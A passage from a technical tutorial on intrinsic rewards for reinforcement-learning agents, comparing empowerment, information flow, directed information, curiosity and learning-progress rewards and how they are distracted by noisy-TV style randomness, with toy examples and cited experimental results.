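The ordinary noisy TV yields no reward here, so a designer who tested the reward only with flickering static would miss the fault. The clock yields almost as much reward as the frozen picture, even though it keeps moving, because its current position determines its next one.

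A reward of this kind can also correlate with exploration in the data but fail to produce exploration when the agent maximises it. The whole-batch reward is H(S') − H(S'|A,S), and Belikov points out that the first term is the same for every episode in the batch, so it doesn't indicate which actions led to a greater variety of states. The agent can then increase its reward only by making the next state easier to predict, which may mean returning to a few predictable places.

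The negatives can also be too easy to rule out. In Belikov's example from a strategy game, the correct frame shows the player's base with five workers in daylight, a few seconds after the present frame. The negatives show other parts of the map, other enemies and other armies. The network can pick the correct frame without using the action, and its loss soon falls almost to zero. With 64 candidates, the estimate can't exceed log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and the scenery alone may reach that limit. The agent's control then can't raise the estimate, so learning stops before the network has learned what the actions do.

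The shuffle test detects this error too. In the room with the lamp and the frozen picture, shuffling the actions reduces the whole-batch reward from 5 bits to 4 instead of to 0, because the remaining 4 bits come from the state.

The remedy is to take the negatives from the same starting state under other actions. An agent in a complicated world seldom returns to exactly the same state, so Belikov suggests generating the alternatives with a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. The agent takes a recorded state, draws other actions from its policy and simulates the outcome of each. The network must then identify which outcome belongs to the action the agent actually took. Every candidate shows the same frozen picture, so the network has to use the lamp to tell them apart.

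The agent must draw these other actions with the policy's probabilities, so that they sometimes include the action it really took. If it instead compares the lamp's real outcome with 15 simulated outcomes that all come from the *other* button, the network always identifies the real one, and the estimate rises to log₂ 16 = 4 bits, although a lamp with two settings carries only 1. With properly drawn alternatives, about half match the real outcome, and the estimate stays below 1 bit.

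### Actions that copy the world

Even with unlimited samples and the right negatives, a common cause of actions and outcomes can still raise the reward.

In Belikov's example, a dealer draws a random card at each step and adds it to a stack on the table. A robot waves its left hand if the card is red and its right hand if it is black. Anyone who examines the stack at the end can tell which hand the robot waved at every step. Ten cards carry 10 bits about ten waves, although the robot has had no effect on the cards.

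Fixing the starting state does not prevent this, because the dealer draws the cards after the start and the robot responds to each one. If the state we measure from already included the present card, the wave would be certain in advance and would earn nothing. The error therefore affects agents that react to what they see during a sequence, but not agents that commit to all their actions at the start, because they can't copy cards they haven't seen.

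Belikov compares two ways to calculate the reward for such a sequence. Both use an inverse model q that infers the actions from the first and last states, but they subtract different probabilities. The *marginal objective* subtracts the probability of the whole sequence as judged from the start:

log₂ q(actions|S_k,s₀) − log₂ p(actions|s₀)

Before the dealer draws any cards, each of the 2¹⁰ sequences of ten waves is equally likely. Given the stack, the correct sequence has probability 1, so the reward is 0 − log₂(1/2¹⁰) = 10 bits. The marginal objective is an ordinary mutual information, and copying maximizes it.

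The *causal objective* instead subtracts the probability that the policy gave each action at the moment of choosing it, after the robot had seen the latest card:

log₂ q(actions|S_k,s₀) − ∑ log₂ π(aₜ|everything seen so far)

The card determines the wave, so each probability is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The reward for copying ten cards is therefore 0 − 0 = 0. This version is also easier to compute, because the agent's policy gives the probability of each action as the agent acts. For the marginal objective, an agent that reacts to what it sees would have to approximate the probability of the whole sequence, for example by simulating many episodes.

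But the causal objective, unlike mutual information, can have a negative average. Suppose the robot still copies one card, but the dealer then removes it, leaving the table blank. The blank table doesn't show which wave the robot made, so the inverse model gives each wave a probability of 1/2. The robot chose its wave with probability 1, so the reward is log₂(1/2) − log₂ 1 = −1 bit.

The robot could avoid this loss by waving at random, which would earn −1 − (−1) = 0. The causal objective therefore rewards an agent for ignoring what it sees when the final state doesn't show how it responded. This could be a serious fault in a robot that has to step aside for people. If it steps left for some people and right for others, and its final position doesn't show which way it went, it loses one bit each time.

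Rewarding the agent for revealing a skill label, instead of for revealing its actions, avoids both problems. The dealer's cards can't influence a label that the agent chose before the dealer drew them. A robot that copies every card under every label reveals nothing about the label, so it earns 0 but isn't penalized for reacting to the cards.

### Setting the action from outside

To find out whether an action has an effect, an experimenter can set the action regardless of what normally determines it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it as do(a). In the card example, someone who sees the robot wave left knows that the card is red, so p(red|left) = 1. If the experimenter makes the robot wave left by remote control, the card is as likely to be red as before, so p(red|do(left)) = 1/2.

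In 2008, Ay and Polani, in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, built a measure of the strength of a causal effect on this idea and called it information flow. As *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains, it has the same form as mutual information, but with interventions in place of observations. From a starting state s it is

I(A→S'|s) = ∑ p(a) ∑ p(s'|do(a),s) log₂ [ p(s'|do(a),s) / ∑ p(a') p(s'|do(a'),s) ]

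The last sum runs over all actions a' the agent could have taken. For the waving robot, the odds of each card colour are even whichever hand it waves, so the ratio is always 1 and the information flow is 0. For the lamp, each button makes one setting certain, so the ratio is 2 and the flow is 1 bit.

The starting state still matters when we intervene, as in the push-button lamp example. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) describes how Ay and Polani account for this by setting background variables to chosen values while randomising the cause.

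An agent can run the experiment on itself by letting a random number generator choose some of its actions. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) notes that measuring a causal effect requires disturbing the source in some such way. If the generator is independent of everything else, the frequencies observed after these actions estimate p(s'|do(a),s), and ordinary mutual information calculated from them is information flow.

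*Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) raises two objections to information flow. Intervening changes the system, so it is unclear how well the result describes the system when left alone. The measure also has no chain rule, so we can't expect the flows from separate steps to add up to the flow from a whole sequence. The first objection matters little if the designer wants to know what the agent *could* control, which is what empowerment measures, but it matters more if the reward is for what the agent normally does. The second is a reason to randomise complete sequences when an effect takes several steps to appear.

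Some measures that use interventions are unsuitable as rewards. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) contrasts information flow with causal information gain, which measures how much intervening reduces the entropy of the outcome. If an agent in the remote room never asks for a picture, the screen is always blank and its entropy is 0. If an experimenter then presses both buttons equally often, the screen's entropy given the button pressed averages 2 bits. The causal information gain is therefore 0 − 2 = −2 bits, even though the buttons clearly affect the screen. Information flow from the same presses is 1 bit.

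### Directed information

Sometimes a designer has only a record of past behaviour and can't intervene. *Directed information* uses the order of events in the record to separate the agent's influence on its observations from their influence on the agent. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues define the information from actions to observations over n steps as

I(A→O) = ∑ I(A₁,…,Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁,…,Oᵢ₋₁)

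Each term measures how much the actions so far improve a prediction of the next observation, given all the earlier observations. In the card example, past waves do not help predict the next card, so every term is 0. The final stack contains only cards the robot has already seen, so it adds nothing either. Information in the other direction, from cards to waves, is 1 bit per card. By a conservation law, the two directions add up to the total mutual information, which for ten cards is 0 + 10 = 10 bits.

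Unlike the causal objective, directed information is never negative. For arbitrary intervals, Abel and colleagues also condition on everything that came before the interval. This removes the influence of earlier common causes, such as an event at the first step that determines both an action at the third and an observation at the fourth.

Conditioning on the past works only if the record contains the common cause. Suppose a separate sensor reads each card and triggers the wave, while the robot's recorded observations show only the final stack. Directed information then attributes 1 bit per card to the waves, as mutual information does.

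Directed information can also fail to detect real control. Suppose the robot writes each card's colour in a notebook instead of waving, and the dealer then removes the cards. The robot controls what the notebook says, because it could have written anything. But someone who has seen the cards can predict what the notebook says without knowing the robot's actions, so the directed information is 0. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) describes a similar failure in transfer entropy, a related measure for pairs of time series. If two series copy each other at every step, transfer entropy is zero in both directions, because each series' own past predicts its future.

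The following values are in bits per card. Information flow assumes that an experimenter picks both actions equally often, and the other columns describe the robot's own behaviour:

| What the robot does | Marginal objective | Causal objective | Directed information | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves according to the card, which stays on the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waves according to the card, which the dealer removes | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
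| Writes down the card, which the dealer removes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Writes down a random colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only information flow gives 1 bit in both notebook examples and 0 in both waving examples. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi's account of a March 2026 seminar, reports that Abel himself was cautious about equating directed information with interventional causality, saying that the two can differ when one conditions on the past.

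*Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus* (2011) gives a condition under which a record is enough to estimate the effects of intervening. If little information flows from the observations to the actions, what followed each action in the record is close to what would have followed an intervention. The robot that writes random colours meets this condition, and all four measures agree. If an agent reacts strongly to its surroundings, the condition fails, and a designer who wants to measure the agent's control has to randomise some of its actions.

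### A test procedure

A reward that was always zero would pass every test for noise. The designer should therefore start with something the agent controls to a known degree, such as the lamp, which should earn 1 bit. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* suggests a more demanding version, a row of rooms in which a lever's influence over a light rises from nothing to complete control. If the lever sets the light half the time and a fair coin sets it otherwise, the correct reward is about 0.19 bits. The designer can then run five tests in this order:

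1. Add noise. Put a TV beside the lamp, first with a new random picture at every step and then with one that stays frozen for the whole episode. A sound reward remains at 1 bit with either picture, and falls to 0 if the designer disconnects the lamp. A reward that rises to 5 bits with both pictures is probably outcome entropy. One that rises only with the frozen picture probably uses negatives from the whole batch. The designer should also train an agent that can walk away from the TV, because training can lead it to noise that a random agent rarely meets. It should not spend extra time at the screen.

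2. Shuffle the actions among samples from the same starting state, and train any learned model again. A sound reward falls to 0, apart from chance variation. If the remainder shrinks as the designer collects more data, the cause is too few samples. If it doesn't, the reward is counting something that the state alone predicts. This test can't detect a common cause, because shuffling also breaks the link between the robot's waves and the cards.

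3. Randomise the actions, using a random number generator that chooses each one as often as the agent normally does. A sound reward for the lamp stays at 1 bit, and for waving at cards it is 0 both before and after. If the reward drops, the agent may have been copying the world. If the designer randomises only one step in 20, a record of 1,000 steps supplies just 50 useful samples, and the plug-in excess for 16 pictures rises from 0.01 bits to about 0.22. This is why the shuffle test comes first, and the designer should repeat it on the smaller sample. Randomising every movement can also destroy real control that depends on correcting mistakes. An agent that turns an unreliable dial and tries again after a slip should have a random target, but remain free to choose how to reach it.

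4. Add noise that the agent can switch on, as in the remote room. A sound reward here is 1 bit, because the agent really does choose between a random picture and a blank screen. It should stay at 1 bit if the designer replaces the 16 pictures with 256, whereas outcome entropy rises from 3 bits to 5. After training, the agent should still use both buttons about equally. If it presses mostly for pictures, it is earning reward from the noise itself.

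5. Add a controllable toy, such as the dimmer with 64 visible settings. A sound reward here is 6 bits, and the agent will prefer the dimmer to the lamp. A lower number points to a fault in the estimator, such as an inverse model that has not finished learning. If the designer doesn't want an agent that plays with dimmers, a better estimator won't help, but leaving the dimmer out of the outcome will.

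## Separating learnable change from unlearnable noise

A reward for empowerment excludes static because the agent does not control it, whereas curiosity researchers usually exclude it because the agent cannot learn to predict it. They keep the reward for unfamiliar events but discount uncertainty that more data would not reduce.

*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance of how the world works and shrinks with experience, while *aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance and remains. Tossing a bent coin involves both. If the agent considers every degree of bias equally likely, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Someone who knew the bias would still have about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on average, so only the other 0.28 bits are learnable. After a hundred tosses, the agent learns less than 0.01 bits from one more, although the result is still uncertain by about 0.73 bits.

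### Learnable is not the same as controllable

Each combination of the two properties occurs:

| | Controllable | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable | A lamp with unfamiliar buttons | A planet's motion |
| Unlearnable | Random pictures that the agent can call up but not choose | Static on a screen |

An agent can learn to predict a planet, but nothing it does will move one. A reward for learning therefore pays the agent to watch the sky, and an empowerment reward does not. The opposite happens in the remote room, where the agent has 1 bit of empowerment but, once it knows what the buttons do, nothing left to learn. (The lower left cell is never entirely pure. Controlling something means changing its probabilities, and an agent can learn those. Only the choice of picture stays unlearnable.)

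The rewards for learning and for empowerment also differ over time. Suppose the lamp's buttons have two equally likely wirings. The first press shows which is right and teaches the agent 1 bit, and later presses teach it nothing. If a planet has four equally likely orbits and one sighting identifies the right one, the agent learns 2 bits from that sighting and nothing from later ones. Its empowerment stays at 1 bit in the lamp room and 0 bits under the planet. Once an agent knows how a dimmer with 64 settings works, a reward for learning therefore gives it a reason to leave, but a reward for empowerment does not.

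### Information gain

*Information gain* is the exact measure of what an observation teaches. If θ stands for the unknown laws of the world and h for everything the agent has seen so far, the expected gain from action a is

I(S';θ|a,h) = H(S'|a,h) − H(S'|a,θ,h)

Information gain has the same form as the mutual information between action and outcome, but it subtracts the aleatoric entropy, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the environment's laws. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that the average reward for surprise equals information gain plus aleatoric entropy. In the TV room, an agent that knows the odds gains no information but still gets a surprise reward of 4 bits, all from chance. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that an agent rewarded for surprise prefers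 to keep a random display switched on, however much weight it gives to the distant future.

Computing information gain exactly requires a probability for every possible set of laws, which is infeasible in a rich environment. One approximation trains several models separately and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. For a pixel that is randomly +1 or −1, every model eventually predicts the average, 0, so the disagreement disappears even though the prediction errors remain. However, training several models takes more computation than training one.

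### Subtracting the predicted noise

A cheaper approach estimates the aleatoric part and removes it. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, an earlier version of *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*, used one network that predicts two things for every pixel, its next value and the variance around that value. The reward is

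r = average over pixels of (squared error − η × predicted variance)

where η is a weight that they set to 1 or 2. With η = 1, a random pixel has a squared error of 1 and, after training, a predicted variance of 1, so it earns nothing. The network can't excuse all its errors by predicting enormous variances, because its training penalises those too.

However, the network can also predict high variance for changes it has not yet learned to predict. Before it has learned how the lamp works, it may predict a value of 0 with a variance of 1. The reward is then 0, although there is something to learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean separation of learnable change from noise, and that variance estimates may be unreliable in the unfamiliar states an exploring agent visits.

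The method nevertheless worked in their tests. In grids of four or six rooms, they gave agents an action whose only effect was to fill about half of the next observation with random numbers. Adding this action greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for raw prediction error, but hardly affected the agent with noise subtraction.

They also found a naturally occurring noisy TV in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks reappear at random places whenever the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept leaving and returning while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Its game score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less of the maze. With noise subtraction, the agent covered more of the maze but scored fewer points, so game scores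 are an unreliable measure of exploration.

A penalty for noise can also keep an agent out of a noisy corridor that leads somewhere new. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) cancels the penalty in states that soon lead to others where the agent still has much to learn.

### Explaining the noise in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to discount noise without estimating its size. In its example, an agent bets that a hidden die will show a 6 and loses. The agent could not have predicted the loss, but it can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from 1 to 5. If the agent understands the rules, that fact fully explains the loss.

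The algorithm goes like this:

1. After each step, one network takes the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a list of numbers, the hindsight vector.
2. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and the vector.
3. A third network tests whether the vector gives away anything about the state or the action. If it does, training penalises the first network.
4. The agent's reward is the reconstruction error plus this penalty, which stayed close to zero in practice.

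In the TV room, the vector can record which picture appeared because the picture doesn't depend on the button, so the reconstruction becomes perfect and the reward falls to zero. In the lamp room, the vector can't record whether the lamp is lit without revealing the button, so the agent keeps earning a reward until the second network has learned what the buttons do. Without the third network, the vector would copy every outcome, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

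Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a method that rewards prediction error, and tested it in a small maze with no task reward. When standing still covered the view with random pixels, the original agent stood still indefinitely, while the agent with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, they randomly replaced some of the agent's actions with its previous action. With curiosity as the only reward, the original agent made no progress, while the agent with hindsight found most of the rooms.

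They also reported much higher scores in Bank Heist, but those are weak evidence about exploration, given what the earlier study found about scores in that game. The maze results come from three runs per setting. If the hindsight vector is too small to hold all the noise, some of it can remain in the reward, and designers seldom know in advance how large the vector must be.

### Learning progress

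Schmidhuber proposed the oldest remedy in 1991, which is to reward the agent when its prediction error falls. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

The obvious measure of progress, how much better the model predicts the latest observation after training on it, gives too much reward. After one head from the bent coin, the agent's probability of heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the measured progress is log₂((2/3)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.42 bits, when the agent learned only 0.28 bits from the toss. For an ideal learner the excess shrinks with experience, but it persists in a network with a fixed learning rate. Suppose the network predicts 0 for a random pixel and each update moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the value it has just seen. The squared error on that value falls from 1 to 0.81, so the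 agent earns 0.19 per pixel from static, although the update doesn't help it predict the next picture.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found this failure in practice. An agent rewarded for the one-step fall in error spent only 14.6 percent of its early training and 32.2 percent of its late training in the predictable part of its world. It could do worse than an agent that moved at random. Later methods change the comparison. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes one that compares the current model's error with that of a slowly updated reference model.

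*Beyond Noisy-TVs* instead compares the error on a new observation with the error that the agent would have expected before its latest update:

1. A first network predicts the next observation from the present one and the action. The agent records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
2. The agent keeps the latest errors in a short queue, about a hundred entries long.
3. At each update, the first network trains on past experience, and a second network trains on the queue to predict the first one's error before that update.
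4. The reward is the error that the second network predicts minus the error that the first network actually makes.

The first network is scored on an observation before it trains on it, so it can't earn a reward by memorising static. For random pixels, the expected and actual errors are equal on average and the reward is 0. If the squared error for the lamp halves, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The paper also proves that if the observations contain independent Gaussian noise, the reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain, and that under a further condition the reward is zero only when the gain is zero. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but this lower bound does not show that a larger reward always reflects more learning.

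### Noise that is present and noise that the agent triggers

Some noise is present in a place whatever the agent does there, and some appears only when the agent takes a certain action. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* calls these state noise and action-triggered noise, and tests both in a simulated three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 reachable states. In one version, a wall of the middle room shows random pixels. In another, standing still replaces the agent's view with a random photograph. Each result is an average over ten runs without any task reward.

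Learning progress covered the most states under both kinds of noise, with 1,434 for the noisy wall and 1,340 for the photographs. Without noise, it covered about 1,269 (inferred from the average over all three mazes), just behind the 1,276 covered by a method that rewards distance from remembered states. The other methods lost the most coverage under action-triggered noise, which an agent can produce anywhere, whereas it can walk away from a noisy wall.

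A second test used a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and showed random numbers. These are the results for four of the seven methods:

| Reward | Bins visited without noise | Bins visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
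| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Four of the six rival methods beat learning progress when there was no noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because the test used five runs and learning progress's results varied by about 15 percentage points. Protection against noise worsens performance when there is no noise, so a designer who knows that the environment is deterministic has no reason to use it.

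When idle actions that showed photographs were added to Atari games as noise, the learning-progress method's score fell by 3.9 percent in Space Invaders and 4.7 percent in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without this noise lost its entire score when the noise was added.

### Combining curiosity with empowerment

An agent that learns only about what it can predict may still spend its time studying things it can't control, such as planets, and one that seeks only control may never find out what it could control. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared information gain, empowerment and combinations of the two in a grid world with walls, lava and ice. The agent started in a corner room with a narrow exit. Lava killed it, and on ice it slipped at random.

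Their first agent was tabular. It knew its position and direction and kept a table of how often each action had led to each next state. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often slid from the ice into lava. An agent can't learn to predict the exact direction of a slip, but it can learn the odds of each direction after many slips.

The agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting state. The reward measured control only one step ahead, and turning left, turning right and moving forward give three distinct outcomes, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, in almost any safe place. The agent also computed empowerment from its own table, which initially made all next states equally likely after every action, so unvisited places seemed to offer no control. When the two rewards were added together, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the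 ice once it learned that it had little control there.

The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns its own description of the world from images. With empowerment alone, it explored the first room but didn't get through the exit. The combined rewards helped this agent less than they helped the tabular one.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of world, each either harmful or harmless and either deterministic or random, and tested them on new layouts with a task reward. Agents trained on information gain did better in deterministic worlds, while those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. In deterministic worlds, empowerment agents settled in open areas far from obstacles. Where walls or balls moved at random, they had to keep moving to stay in control, so they explored. Combinations of the two rewards generally matched or beat either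 one alone.

In the harmless random world, the agent rewarded for information gain kept watching the moving walls. In theory, information gain should prevent this, but the Dreamer agent used a substitute that measured how much each observation changed the model's estimate of the *present state*, rather than its estimate of the world's laws. If the model can tell the TV's 16 pictures apart, this change is 4 bits at every step, however long the agent trains. The substitute rewards surprise, so the result is evidence against the substitute rather than against information gain.

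Whether a designer adds or multiplies the two rewards also matters. A sum rewards the agent for either one, so if an estimator mistakes static for something learnable, the agent receives the full mistaken reward. A product gives nothing for static, because the agent has no control over it. But a product can also miss a new lamp, because it rewards the agent only when it has learned something about the buttons but not everything. Before the agent has learned anything, its model shows no control, and once it has learned everything, there is no information left to gain.

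### What remains unsolved

Measuring learning progress takes a lot of compute when a model must be retrained after every observation. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by using in-context learning, in which a sequence model with fixed weights improves its predictions as its input grows. Their reward compares two sets of predictions of everything that happens later, one made with the latest observation in the input and one with it hidden.

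This works for experiments in which each trial's result depends on the agent's choice but not on the previous result. In these experiments, the average reward never exceeds the information gain and approaches it as the sequence gets longer. One test used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind in which one colour in each game produced random feedback. Agents rewarded for surprise learned less about the code than agents that guessed at random, while agents with the new reward still did well.

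In most environments, though, one state affects the next. Suppose a TV shows each random picture for two steps. Seeing a picture for the first time makes the next observation predictable, so the agent gets a reward of 4 bits, although it has learned nothing about how the TV works. It can earn this reward again with every new picture. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that when the next state depends partly on the present one and partly on chance, no reward computed from finitely many of the model's predictions equals information gain in every environment.

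Their positive results also assume that the sequence model predicts as well as an ideal statistician. A model trained on randomly chosen actions may predict badly once a curious agent chooses more informative ones, and retraining the model during learning would change the reward the agent is learning from. A fixed input length also limits how much experience the model can use, which matters for an agent that learns over one long life instead of many short episodes.

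### When to reward learning, control or both

Learnability is the right criterion if the agent's job is to gather knowledge. A robot that builds a star catalogue should watch planets, but an empowerment reward would give it no reason to, because it can't affect how they move.

Control is the better criterion when the agent already has a good model and must stay able to act, as with a drone that has to keep free space around it. It also suits environments where random events are dangerous and the agent doesn't need to learn their exact odds.

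An agent needs both rewards if it must first find out what it can do in an unfamiliar place and then use those abilities. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) adds that the two can support each other, because an agent whose learning has stalled may need better senses or new ways to act before it can learn more. Adding the two rewards together is a reasonable start, since the sum leads the agent to places where its model doesn't yet show any control. Mantiuk and colleagues suggest changing the balance to suit the environment but have not tested this.

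## Separating controllable variables from the rest of the state

Before calculating any reward, a designer can also remove the variables that the agent cannot affect. Noise in those variables then cannot affect the reward, so even a simple reward, such as a count of reachable states, can work. The designer has to find out which variables to remove and be careful with those that the agent cannot affect but needs to know about.

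### The exogenous factorisation

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the state into a part x that the agent can affect and an exogenous part e that it cannot. (They use the letters the other way round.) For every action a, the transition probabilities must satisfy

P(x',e'|x,e,a) = P(x'|x,e,a) × P(e'|e)

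The second factor contains neither x nor the action, so e changes independently of both. The first factor contains e, so e may influence x. In driving, for example, e could include rain, which makes the road slippery but isn't affected by how the car is driven.

In the lamp-and-TV room, x is the lamp and e is the picture, so rewards computed from x alone measure only the lamp. Outcome entropy falls from 5 bits for the whole state to 1 bit for x, which equals the mutual information between button and outcome. The number of reachable states falls from 32 to 2, and the variance from 5 to 1.

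Predictions of the lamp become accurate because the button always determines whether the lamp is on. If x, the controllable part of the state, is partly random, that randomness stays in the reward, as with the dial that sometimes slips. In the remote room, the button changes the screen's probabilities, so the whole screen is part of x and its outcome entropy remains 3 bits.

The factorisation also explains why a noisy TV can capture an agent only if the agent can choose whether to watch it. A screen that was in view wherever the agent went would add 4 bits to the outcome entropy at every step under every policy, so it would not favour one policy over another. In the building with 99 lamp rooms and one TV room, the agent has this choice because its position determines whether the picture is in view, even though the picture itself is exogenous.

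Many splits can satisfy the formula. Putting everything into x and leaving e empty always does, so a useful method has to look for the largest possible e or the smallest possible x.

### Removing the exogenous part of a task reward

Dietterich and colleagues developed the factorisation for task rewards. Suppose the reward is a sum of two parts, one of which depends only on e:

R = R_exo(e) + R_end(x,e,a)

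The highest expected total reward then splits the same way, into V_exo(e) + V_end(x,e). No action changes the first term, so any policy optimal for R_end alone is optimal for the full reward. Removing R_exo can only change how fast the agent learns.

For example, a self-driving car that learns the quickest route to the office gets a reward that depends mostly on other people's traffic. It needs many trips to average the traffic out before it can see the effect of its own choices. Whether subtracting the traffic helps depends on the variance of the total reward:

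Var(total) = Var(exo) + Var(end) + 2 Cov(exo,end)

Removing the exogenous reward reduces variance only if Var(exo) > −2 Cov(exo, end). If the exogenous reward tends to be high when the endogenous reward is low, the two partly cancel, and removing the exogenous reward can leave the agent with a noisier signal.

To find e, Dietterich and colleagues let the agent act on the full reward and record what happens. They then search for combinations of state variables whose next values, given their present values, depend on neither the action nor the other variables. They measure this dependence with partial correlation, which is fast to compute but can miss nonlinear effects. They then use linear regression to predict the reward from e, and subtract this prediction from the original reward to get the agent's new reward.

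One test of the cleaned reward used a simulator built from five days of hourly data on 105 cells of a mobile phone network. The agent set the signal level at which phones may switch frequency bands, and its penalty was the percentage of users with low bandwidth. With the cleaned reward, learning converged in 165 steps. With the full reward, the agent had made 73 percent of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps. In a second test, designed to violate the variance condition, an agent given the true decomposition learned more slowly than one with the full reward. In both tests, every agent saw the entire state, including e.

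### The exogenous block model

A camera image doesn't arrive with its variables listed. The exogenous block model, which Efroni and colleagues proposed in 2022, describes an agent that sees only a mixture. In the version that Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, use, it has three parts:

- The controllable state has finitely many values and changes deterministically: x' = T(x,a).
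- The noise changes by itself: e' is drawn from P(e'|e).
- The agent sees an observation o drawn from Q(o|x,e), and each observation can come from only one pair (x,e).

The last condition guarantees that there is an encoder φ, a function that recovers x from the observation. The agent has to learn it.

The noise may be correlated over time, like a frozen TV picture or pedestrians crossing the background of a video. Such noise causes trouble for methods that keep whatever helps predict the future. One of these is bisimulation, which gives two states similar descriptions if they lead to similar rewards now and later. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, tested a standard implementation in a simulated maze with five added noise variables. Its descriptions were mostly unaffected by noise drawn independently at each step, but were much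 more sensitive to noise correlated over time, because the implementation's internal model could predict that noise.

The block model is stricter than Dietterich and colleagues' factorisation. Because T is deterministic, outcome entropy computed on x equals mutual information. T also doesn't depend on e, so the model excludes slippery roads as well as unreliable dials. Strictly speaking, it also excludes an agent that can turn its back on the TV, because the agent's view would then not show the picture.

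### Features that reveal the action

The most common way to learn φ is to train it together with an inverse model. Here the inverse model only determines what the agent's description of the world contains, whereas earlier its success was itself the reward.

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. An encoder turns each observation o into a list of numbers, φ(o), called features. An inverse model guesses the agent's action from the features before and after it, φ(o) and φ(o'), so training favors features that capture what the action changes. The agent's reward is its error in predicting the next observation's features, rather than the raw image.

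This reward disappears once the agent can predict its own effects. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the size of the change in the features instead:

r = ‖φ(o') − φ(o)‖ / √N(o')

N(o') is the number of times the agent has been in the new state during the current episode. Dividing by its square root shrinks the reward for switching back and forth between two states. If the only feature is a lamp with values −1 and +1, the first flip gives a reward of 2, and a flip to a setting the agent has seen 32 times gives 2/√32 ≈ 0.35.

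Noise can still affect the reward through the count, even when the features exclude it. Suppose the agent counts whole observations and a TV stands beside the lamp. After 64 steps of random pressing, the agent has seen each lamp setting about 32 times, but each of the 32 combinations of lamp and picture only about twice. The reward for a flip is then about 2/√2 ≈ 1.41, four times as much as without the TV. Counting features instead of observations would prevent this.

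Training with an inverse model also does not make the encoder remove anything, because the model could predict the action just as well from a copy of the whole image. To remove noise, the designer has to train the encoder to produce the smallest description that still reveals the action. In the remote room, that description records only whether the screen is blank. This reduces the outcome entropy from 3 bits to the 1 bit the agent controls, which could not be done by choosing among ready-made variables.

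### Effects that appear later

A one-step inverse model can miss things that the agent controls with a delay. Suppose each action sets a switch up or down, and a lamp is lit whenever the switch was up one step earlier and dark otherwise. The switch's new position always identifies the action, so the smallest encoder keeps the switch and discards the lamp. In two steps the agent can reach all four combinations of switch and lamp, which is 2 bits of empowerment, but a reward computed on the encoder's features measures only 1 bit because they don't distinguish a lit lamp from a dark one.

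*Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* (2022) discusses a counterexample by Efroni and colleagues in which the inverse model has the same general fault of giving one description to states that an exploring agent needs to tell apart.

Looking further ahead solves the problem with the lamp. If the model has to guess the *first* of two actions, the final switch position doesn't help, because it shows the second action. The lamp shows the first. AC-State, which Lamb and colleagues proposed in 2022, generalises this:

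1. Record a long run of observations and actions.
2. Pick two observations k steps apart, with k chosen at random from 1 to K.
3. Train a classifier to guess the first action from φ of the first observation, φ of the last, and k.
4. Among the encoders that make the best guesses possible, choose the one with the fewest distinct outputs.
5. Count the transitions between these outputs to obtain a map of the controllable states.

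Lamb and colleagues argued that K needs to be no larger than D, the most steps that the shortest route between any two controllable states can take. Levine and colleagues disproved this with a world of four states. From state a, left leads to b and right leads to d. Both actions lead from b to c, from c to a, and from d to a. The shortest route from b to d takes three steps, and no two states are farther apart, so D = 3.

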